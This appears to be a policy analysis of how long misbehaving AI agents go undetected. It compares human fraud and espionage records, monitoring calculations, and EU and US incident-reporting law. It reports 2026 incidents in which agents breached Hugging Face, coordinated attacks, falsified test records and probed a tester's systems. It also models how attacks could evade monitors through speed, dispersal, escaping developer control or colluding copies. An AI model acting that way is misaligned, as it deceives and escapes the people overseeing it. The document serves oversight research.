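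The cases were also discovered close together, partly because one discovery prompted a search for others. Anthropic's three breaches involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 it reviewed. Anthropic searched only cybersecurity tests, and AISI was still auditing its own past tests when it published. A breach in other work could have started just as early and still be undetected.

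## Whether the human record carries over to AI

If overseers noticed misbehaving AI systems as quickly as Mandiant's clients notice intruders, they would catch about three quarters of the systems within 30 days, but only one in 20 within a day. Detection at that speed would give some protection against slow harm but very little against fast harm. AI systems also differ from human intruders in ways that could make them easier or harder to catch, and much depends on whether anyone reads the records the systems leave.

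### What human detection rates would imply

In the constant-rate model, the chance of catching an actor before it does harm depends only on the time to harm, *t*, divided by the median lag, *M*:

share caught in time = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*M*)

| Median lag | Harm after 1 hour | After 1 day | After 1 week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all intrusions, 2025) | 0.2% | 5% | 29% | 77% |
| 122 days (espionage intrusions, 2025) | 0.02% | 0.6% | 4% | 16% |
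| 12 months (workplace fraud) | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 6% |

These figures hold only if overseers eventually catch everyone. If they only ever catch a third of actors, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for corporate fraud, every figure in the table falls by two thirds. The chance of detection within 30 days is then 26 per cent for the shortest median, 5 per cent for espionage and 2 per cent for workplace fraud. That estimate is based on large American companies, and nobody knows whether it holds for computer intruders.

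The model fits the early part of the human records fairly well. It predicts that 29 per cent of workplace frauds are detected within six months, compared with 33 per cent in ACFE's survey. Using the 2023 median of 10 days, it predicts that 38 per cent of intrusions end within a week, compared with Mandiant's figure of 43 per cent. Both predictions are slightly too low, probably because careless actors get caught early. The model does much worse on intrusions that last for months, but those errors hardly affect the estimated chance of detection within 30 days.

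None of these records tests the model over a period of hours, so the left-hand columns are extrapolations. Some checks also either work immediately or don't work at all. Investigators intercepted 28 per cent of American spies since 1990 before they passed on anything, whereas a constant detection rate with a median time to detection of two years would predict almost none. A good check at the point of entry can therefore do much better than the table suggests.

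### Actors that work faster

An actor that does the same harm ten times faster leaves overseers a tenth of the time to notice. At the median detection time for espionage, shortening the time to harm from 30 days to three lowers the chance of detection from 16 per cent to less than 2 per cent. At the 14-day median, it lowers the chance from 77 per cent to 14 per cent.

AI attackers could realistically work ten times as fast as human ones. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours, while Mandiant's human red teams need five to seven days to reach their objectives. The comparison is loose, because the targets and objectives differed and hundreds of agents took part in the attack. With a median detection time of 14 days, the chance of detecting an intruder within 13 hours is less than 3 per cent.

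Hugging Face cut the agents off two days after they entered its production systems. Under the model, the chance of catching an intruder that soon is about 9 per cent. One early detection is weak evidence that AI attackers are easier to catch than human ones, but hundreds of agents working at once probably leave more traces than a few careful people.

Speed helps an actor evade checks that happen only from time to time, such as a monthly reconciliation, a yearly audit or a colleague who happens to look, but not a monitor that reads every action. If an attack takes 50 forbidden actions and the monitor has an independent 5 per cent chance of recognising each one, it will catch 92 per cent of such attacks, whether they last a month or a minute. Most of the detection lags in the human record come from occasional checks, so the table is a better guide to AI systems whose records people read weeks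 later than to systems under live monitoring.

When monitoring is live, speed matters mainly for the response. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. That would have been too slow to stop an attack lasting minutes, even if a monitor had recognised its first step.

### How much work a model can do unaided

A model's speed matters only if the model can carry out a harmful operation. METR measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and reports that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

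The doubling time is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, an estimated horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

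Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such figures greatly overstate what models can do in real work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times the task length OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times the length Google found. Models are also weaker on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

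Weak judgement may limit a model's ability to stay hidden more than its ability to break in. Breaking in gives clear feedback, because an intruder can immediately see whether a stolen password works. Staying hidden gives much less, because defenders who notice an intruder may watch without revealing that they know. A model could still become good at hiding if its training rewarded it for getting past a monitor.

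The record of state-backed hackers offers a way to estimate how long a large AI attack would take. Suppose that the attack needs *W* hours of skilled human labour. A model runs *N* copies, each working *V* times as fast as a person, and devotes a share *F* of its effort to the attack while doing its assigned work the rest of the time. The attack then takes

*W* / (*N* × *V* × *F*) hours

An attack on a well-defended government target would plausibly take at least 10,000 hours of labour. The table shows how long that would take a model whose copies work five times as fast as people, and the chance of detection in that time if the median time to detection is 122 days, as it is for espionage.

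| Situation | Copies | Share of effort on the attack | Time needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training under close supervision | 10 | 0.1% | 23 years | Almost 100% |
| Ordinary use | 100 | 1% | 12 weeks | 38% |
| Running outside its developer's control | 100 | 100% | 20 hours | 0.5% |

A model that hides an attack among ordinary work takes longer to finish it, much like a thief who steals slowly to avoid detection. If the model escapes supervision, it can stop doing the ordinary work and finish the same attack in a hundredth of the time. Spreading the attack out gains nothing against a monitor that reads every action, because the number of forbidden actions stays the same.

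The calculation assumes that each copy is as good as a skilled hacker and that the copies can divide the work perfectly. Current models fall well short of the first assumption. A 10,000-hour project is about 370 times as long as METR's highest time horizon, and closing that gap would take two and a half years even if the time horizon kept doubling at the same rate.

Models have made more progress in dividing work. METR reports that during the Hugging Face incident, one agent became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

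### Records, reruns and a view inside

Investigators of human intrusions must reconstruct events from the logs that survive, but an AI developer can keep every action a model takes and the reasoning it writes, and search these records later. Anthropic took only two days to find three breaches in its old test records.

Investigators can also put the same model back into the same situation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations. METR also wants them to search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, test whether removing some of it changes the behaviour.

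Overseers can run an AI model through the same situation many times to reveal even rare misbehaviour, which the FBI could not do with Aldrich Ames. If a model misbehaves in one out of every 1,000 runs of a situation, about 3,000 reruns give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, provided that the model does not recognise the reruns as tests.

Ames also passed two lie-detector tests, but with an AI model, researchers can examine the internal computations directly. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things that overseers can observe: a model's internal computations, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other AI systems. It concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems.

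It also predicts that the conditions those methods depend on will get worse. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind that summary, draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse. For example, developers could build models that reason entirely in their internal states instead of in text, which would deprive overseers of one of their best sources of evidence. The experts disagreed about whether such models will replace today's. Developers might not notice some of the losses, because they do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

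Taylor and colleagues published their report in May 2026, two months before the attacks on Hugging Face and others came to light. The attacks are consistent with its finding that existing methods largely work, because the developers and testers had mostly not applied those methods. The attacks also show that complete records cannot speed up detection if nobody reads them. Agents can also falsify records, as some did in the OpenAI case.

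### No colleagues to tip anyone off

Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey. If tips stopped and every other method kept working at the same constant rate, the median lag before detection would rise from 12 months to 21. Tips from employees exposed about 24 per cent of all the frauds, and if only those tips stopped, the median would rise to 16 months.

An AI system has no spouse who might report it, as John Walker's former wife reported him, and no personal spending for colleagues to notice, such as a house bought with cash. Coworkers, customers and victims may still notice something wrong. But while the people around a thief often know what is normal in that job, few people know what is normal for an AI agent that has worked alone through the night. Other AI agents might know, but those that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face are not known to have alerted anyone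 at OpenAI.

Unlike a human spy, an AI system has no private life in which to hide. Ames could meet a Soviet diplomat in person, and Hanssen could stop spying for years and then resume. Everything a model does happens on computers that somebody controls, and its messages to the outside world cross networks that its developer can monitor. A developer that monitored all of this might not miss the warning signs. This advantage disappears if the model copies itself to computers that its developer does not control.

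### Many copies of one model

Catching one copy of a model is much stronger evidence about the other copies than catching one dishonest employee is about other employees. Suppose a monitor has a 1 per cent chance of recognising a certain kind of theft. If 500 copies of a model attempt it and the chances are independent, the monitor has a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. The developer can then correct or withdraw all 500.

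However, the chances of catching each copy may not be independent. Copies of one model may well choose the same trick because they have had the same training, and if the monitor cannot recognise that trick, it will miss all 500. In the extreme case where the monitor catches either every copy or none, its chance of catching any of them is still 1 per cent. The copies could also do harm at the same time, before the first detection leads to a correction.

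Shared aims can also make copies more loyal to one another than human accomplices are. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 50 agents joined the main message board within hours of its first message and sent over 1,000 messages. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. These agents stood to lose only a score, while a human accomplice who took such risks could lose a job or go to prison.

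A lack of fear can also make a model easier to detect. AISI describes a model given a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, and this set off a security alert. A thief who feared prison would probably have stopped sooner. Current models may therefore be less cautious than the spies and thieves in the human record, but this may not hold for later models.

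### Relying on AI to watch AI

An auditor can read only so many documents, but a developer can run as many copies of a monitoring model as it can afford. The monitors' accuracy depends partly on which models the developer uses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a monitoring model reviewed AI agents' actions and tried to flag the agents that were pursuing an extra task alongside their main one. The monitor's accuracy varied with its strength relative to the agent.

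A developer's most capable model is therefore especially hard to monitor, because the developer has no stronger model to watch it. The developer could use a second copy of the same model, which would be better than a weaker model at interpreting the first copy's methods. But the second copy might also share the first one's tendency to break rules, and so fail to report the misbehaviour. Banks do not face this problem when they hire auditors, because an auditor's honesty does not depend on the staff's.

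People can check only a small part of the monitors' work. METR and Redwood's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long agent records from the Hugging Face incident. They spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, some of it on experiments, and still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. At that rate, about $300 per record, reading all 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July would cost more than $40 million. Anthropic's search was much cheaper because it looked for signs of a specific problem, but such a search can miss problems nobody has thought of.

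Testers outside the companies have even less time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they sometimes get only days with a model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to get, and that limited access can prevent thorough testing. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that cheating and evaluation awareness also make testing harder.

### Models of detection built for AI

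Some researchers have modelled the detection of dangerous AI directly instead of borrowing rates from human cases. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, consider how long testers take to notice that AI systems have become more dangerous than some agreed threshold. Each test can detect a certain level of danger, and the testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. If the tests are equally sensitive at all levels, the chance that testers have noticed the crossing is

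1 − exp(−*rd*)

Here *d* is how far the system's true level of danger has passed the threshold, and *r* is the sensitivity of the tests. The formula is the same as in the constant-rate model, except that AI progress replaces time. Where the tests have a gap, *r* is zero, so a system can become more dangerous throughout that range without becoming more likely to be noticed.

A detection lag that is shorter in months may be no shorter when measured in AI progress. Suppose that testers have an even chance of noticing by the time a system's time horizon is twice the threshold. The median lag is then 3.6 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and a year if they double every year, but the system has passed the threshold by the same amount in both cases. In simulations by Bova and colleagues, uncertainty about the pace of AI progress and competition between developers were the main causes of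 long lags.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has modelled oversight as a race between methods of detecting misbehaviour and ways of escaping them. The model tracks the share of AIs' work on new AI systems that is "uncooperative", meaning that it tends to make later systems misbehave and pass the tendency on. If *m* is the stock of monitors, audits and fixes and *e* is the stock of ways to escape them, overseers observe a share *m*/(*m* + *e*) of the misbehaviour.

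In its central case, EleutherAI assumes that overseers currently observe half of all misbehaviour and that 5 per cent of the work is uncooperative. On these assumptions, the uncooperative share rises to about 25 per cent. It would stay just under 10 per cent if developers' detection and repair methods were three to six times as effective, or if cooperative systems accidentally produced uncooperative ones half as often.

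EleutherAI acknowledges that there is little evidence for its assumption that overseers see half of all misbehaviour. That share is higher than the one third that Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, but the difference means little, because the first figure is a guess and the second measures something else. There is better evidence that overseers miss some misbehaviour. In Anthropic's published reports on its models, newer audits found more misbehaviour than older audits of the same models. Repeating such comparisons could give a minimum for the share that earlier audits missed. It would be a minimum because the newest audits will have missed some misbehaviour too.

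EleutherAI's model also separates misbehaviour that overseers have observed from misbehaviour they have fixed, and only fixes reduce the uncooperative share. This distinction fits the OpenAI case, in which on-call staff learned two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face that agents were exchanging messages through an internal server, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. However, neither this model nor the one by Bova and colleagues predicts how many days a misbehaving system would go unnoticed.

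### Are spies and thieves the wrong comparison?

Perhaps human cases should not guide expectations about AI at all. Forecasters call the past cases used to predict a new one a reference class, and the accuracy of the prediction depends on choosing a suitable class. How long a spy goes undetected depends on greed, fear, friendships and the law, none of which works the same way for a model. A model that misbehaves because of a flaw in its training might have more in common with a faulty product than with a spy.

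Even someone who accepts the comparison has to choose among very different groups of human cases. The median time to detection for workplace fraud is 26 times that for computer intrusions. The chance of detection within 30 days ranges from 6 to 77 per cent depending on the group, before adjusting for cases that are never caught. This range is too wide to support a precise forecast, and the calculation at the start of this section should not be read as one.

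A detection lag depends on the overseers as well as on the actor. AI developers are organisations of people, with on-call staff, security alerts and logs that nobody has time to read. How an organisation handles a warning depends little on whether it concerns a person or a machine. OpenAI failed to act on early warnings about its agents, much as the FBI failed to act on warnings about Hanssen and the SEC on warnings about Madoff.

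The human record is a better guide to how long an effective response takes after the first warning than to how long that warning takes to arrive. The differences between people and AI systems matter most before the warning, because a developer can read every action a model takes, while no employer can do that with its staff. After a warning, staff still have to believe it, pass it on and find someone with the authority to act. Automatic shutdown could remove some of these steps, but only where the developer trusts the alarm enough to let it interrupt the work.

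The few known AI cases do not settle whether the human record carries over to AI. They went undetected for between three days and about four months, which would be ordinary for human intruders, but the similarity could be a coincidence. The AI systems hardly tried to hide and their overseers hardly watched, whereas many human intruders hide carefully from people who are looking. A model that hid as carefully as Ana Montes, under supervision as loose as in those three cases, might go unnoticed for much longer.

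## Measures that shorten the delay, and their state in AI oversight

Laws on advanced AI give developers between one and 15 days to report a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns of it. Hidden activity can run for months before then, and these new laws do much less to shorten that period. Developers can shorten it by searching their records and acting on what their staff notice. They can also gain time by limiting what a model can access.

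### Keeping and searching activity records

In July, Anthropic found its three breaches because it still had the records of its tests. The earliest was in April. If the company had kept records for only the standard 90 days, it would have lost the evidence of any breach before 24 April.

Keeping records does not by itself shorten the detection lag, but it lets overseers catch old cases and date their start. The lag depends on how often someone searches the records and how good the search is. If a developer searches every *k* days, and each search has an independent chance *p* of recognising a violation, then

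mean detection lag = *k* × (1/*p* − 1/2)

If searches run every *k* days, the first comes *k*/2 days after the violation on average, and each failed search adds another *k* days. When the chance *p* that a search finds the violation is one half, the mean lag is 45 days with monthly searches and a day and a half with daily ones. Searching more often doesn't help if the search cannot detect that kind of violation at all.

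The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. The code sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and it binds only those who sign it. The retention rule does not cover the ordinary logs of a model that nobody suspects, which are the kind of record Anthropic needed.

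According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants developers to track early signs of incidents continuously. The Commission thinks these signs are often scattered, and easily lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of the incident.

The main objection to keeping more records is privacy. Logs of everyday use contain customers' documents and conversations, and longer retention exposes more of them to staff and to anyone who steals the logs. This objection is much weaker for internal tests, which need not contain customer data. The incidents disclosed in July and August 2026 all came from tests or training, so a developer could have kept and searched the relevant records with little effect on anyone's privacy.

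### Employees who report concerns

A reporting channel can shorten the detection lag when the person who notices something is not responsible for stopping it. It can also shorten the wait for a response if the warning reaches someone with more authority. In ACFE's survey, the median fraud lasted 11 months in organisations with a channel and 17 in those without, though the channel may not explain the whole gap. At OpenAI, a team saw the agents' message board about a month before security staff did.

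California's SB 53 protects employees who report that a developer has broken the law's binding duties, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. These duties include reporting serious incidents and making no materially false statements about catastrophic risks. An employee who saw agents leaving notes on an internal server would need another ground for protection, because the notes alone would not show that the company had broken any of these duties.

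New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, although it leaves people's rights under other laws intact. It lets any member of the public report an incident to a new state office. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The EU code mentions retaliation only in a list of example signs of a "healthy risk culture". The signs include that the developer does not punish people who give the authorities information from their work about systemic risks, that staff actively use internal channels, and that the company acts appropriately on staff reports. These examples are weaker than a legal duty. No channel or legal protection could have revealed Anthropic's breaches before July, because nobody had noticed them.

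### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The deadlines in SB 53 come from Counsel Stack, a legal database. The other deadlines come from the EU code and the text of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
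| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

SB 53 sets a deadline of 15 days from discovery of the incident, though an analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as 15 days from the incident itself. The AI Act has separate deadlines for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists these as 15 days in general and 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, both counted from awareness.

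All these deadlines shorten the disclosure lag but not the detection lag. Suppose a developer finds unauthorised activity on day 60 and reports it to California 15 days later, on day 75. New York's deadline would bring the report forward to day 63, and instant reporting would bring it to day 60. If the developer had found the activity on day 30, California would have received the report by day 45, even under its slower rule. If the serious harm came on day 40, only faster detection could have prevented it.

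One developer's disclosure can help another detect misbehaviour sooner, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic, but the state laws make little use of this. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2028. California also publishes anonymised information once a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Other developers may therefore hear of a new kind of misbehaviour long after the state does, unless the developer involved announces it.

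Many incidents also fall below the reporting threshold. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a critical safety incident mainly by its consequences. A model's escape from control counts if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. No known AI case from 2026 comes close to meeting either condition.

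An incident can also qualify without any harm if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this definition covers the agents that tried to falsify their test records at OpenAI. The EU code covers the attack on Hugging Face more clearly, because it lists cyberattacks and does not require a death.

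If the reporting deadline runs from when a developer knows of an incident, the developer has a reason not to look too closely. New York reduces this incentive by starting the deadline when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasts this with California, which requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened. Signatories to the EU code are asked to look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to make it easier for users to report them. This provision is the only part of the reporting rules that could directly shorten the detection lag.

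Penalties are small for the largest companies. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of equally capable models must also report but do not face these penalties. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

Developers object that the rules differ from place to place. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as another unique state standard, in tension with federal efforts to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A company might have to write several reports while the same staff are still trying to contain the incident. New York and the EU ease this burden by accepting an incomplete first report. The EU code then requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within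 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Inspection by the European Commission

An inspection can shorten the delay before detection if it uncovers misbehaviour or poor monitoring that the developer has missed. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself. Article 92 of the AI Act (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) allows this when the information from a developer is insufficient or when the Commission is investigating systemic risks.

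*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. Inspectors can also make the developer switch off any logging of their activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn which tests they ran and train its next model to pass them.

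The Commission can appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have worked for any AI developer in the previous 12 months. This would count against companies like Irregular, which know the models well because developers pay them to run tests.

The Commission must announce these inspections by giving the developer its reasons and a time limit for providing access, so the developer can improve its monitoring first. Announced inspections can still deter wrongdoing, as the audits in Olken's trial did, but they are a poor measure of how overseers behave on an ordinary day.

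The Commission also has few inspectors. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that about 40 of the 140 staff in the office, which enforces these rules, work on AI safety. Even yearly inspections that missed nothing would take six months on average to find a continuing problem, longer than the median time to detect espionage in Mandiant's cases.

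So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that in its first requests, in September, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft and monitor their use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily sent documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and requested more.

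The European Commission may next open a formal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is still assessing the companies' replies. An investigation that opens about five months after OpenAI's disclosure cannot shorten the delay in that case. It could shorten delays in later cases if the prospect of a fine of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales persuades developers to watch their tests more closely.

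### Whether internal testing falls outside the law

The strongest legal objection to the investigation is that the AI Act may not cover the tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also leaves open whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

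People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption applies only before a model reaches the market, so its wording favours the lawyers where the model was unreleased at the time but offers much less protection for tests of a model already on sale. The EU code calls for reports of incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but it is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's definition.

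The American state laws deal with internal use more directly. New York requires large developers to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement can speed up disclosure of a risk the company already knows about, but it does not require anyone to search old test records for hidden activity.

### Government access before release

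Testing a model before release can reveal a flaw before any customer is exposed to it. Because the search starts earlier, part of the detection lag passes while the model can do less damage. The UK AI Security Institute already tests some models before release, including Mythos 5.2.

In the EU, signatories of the code must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The text published by the Future of Life Institute allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer supplies an interim report. These reports contain the developer's own account of its tests, so they may miss whatever the developer missed. The EU also aims to have expanded capacity to evaluate models in operation by 2027, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, a statement by the commissioner responsible for technology.

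Access before release would not necessarily have prevented the 2026 incidents, which happened during tests, one of them at a government institute. Models that suspect they are being tested may also behave better for government testers than they do after release. The AI Act does not cover military uses, as the head of the AI Office notes in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

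### More alarms can mean slower detection

Closer monitoring produces more false alarms, and staff can read only a limited number of alarms. Suppose a developer's agents take a million actions a day, one of which is a forbidden step in a hidden operation. A sensitive monitor flags 90 per cent of forbidden steps and one in 1,000 innocent actions, while a less sensitive one flags half of forbidden steps and one in 10,000 innocent actions. Staff pick alarms at random and never return to those they leave unread.

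| Monitor | Alarms per day | Alarms staff can read | Chance of detection per day | Mean time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | About 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 11 days |
| Strict | About 100 | 100 | 50% | 2 days |
| Sensitive | About 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 1.1 days |

With a small staff, the sensitive monitor, which recognises more violations, takes more than five times as long to expose one as the strict monitor does. Hiring ten times as many people makes the sensitive monitor faster than the strict one, but only by about a day. Saving that day is worth the cost of the extra staff if the harm could come within hours.

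A developer could avoid the wait for staff by having every alarm stop the agent automatically. With the sensitive monitor, this would interrupt about 1,000 innocent actions a day, and customers might press the developer to turn it off. Limiting automatic stops to the most dangerous actions, such as creating an administrator account, would cause far fewer interruptions.

### Lengthening the time to harm

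Overseers can also gain time by delaying harm. Under the constant-rate model with a median lag of 14 days, overseers who lengthen the time to harm from one day to 14 raise the share of operations they catch in time from 5 per cent to 50 per cent. To get the same result from faster detection alone, they would have to cut the median lag to one day.

Developers can do this by cutting off internet access, giving agents passwords that soon expire, or requiring a person to approve certain actions. In the AISI incident, a human maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code, which prevented that harm without anyone at AISI having to notice the attempt first. The EU code lists AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and spies. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* explains that developers must keep models in sandboxes to reduce the risk that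 the models copy themselves elsewhere.

Such limits make a model less useful. An agent without internet access cannot do much of the work customers want, and one that waits for approval is much slower. Limits can also fail, as they did at OpenAI.

But even a limit that later fails can give an early warning if someone is alerted when an agent runs into it. OpenAI's agents failed in their first known attempt to reach the internet, and an alert that day would have come about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.
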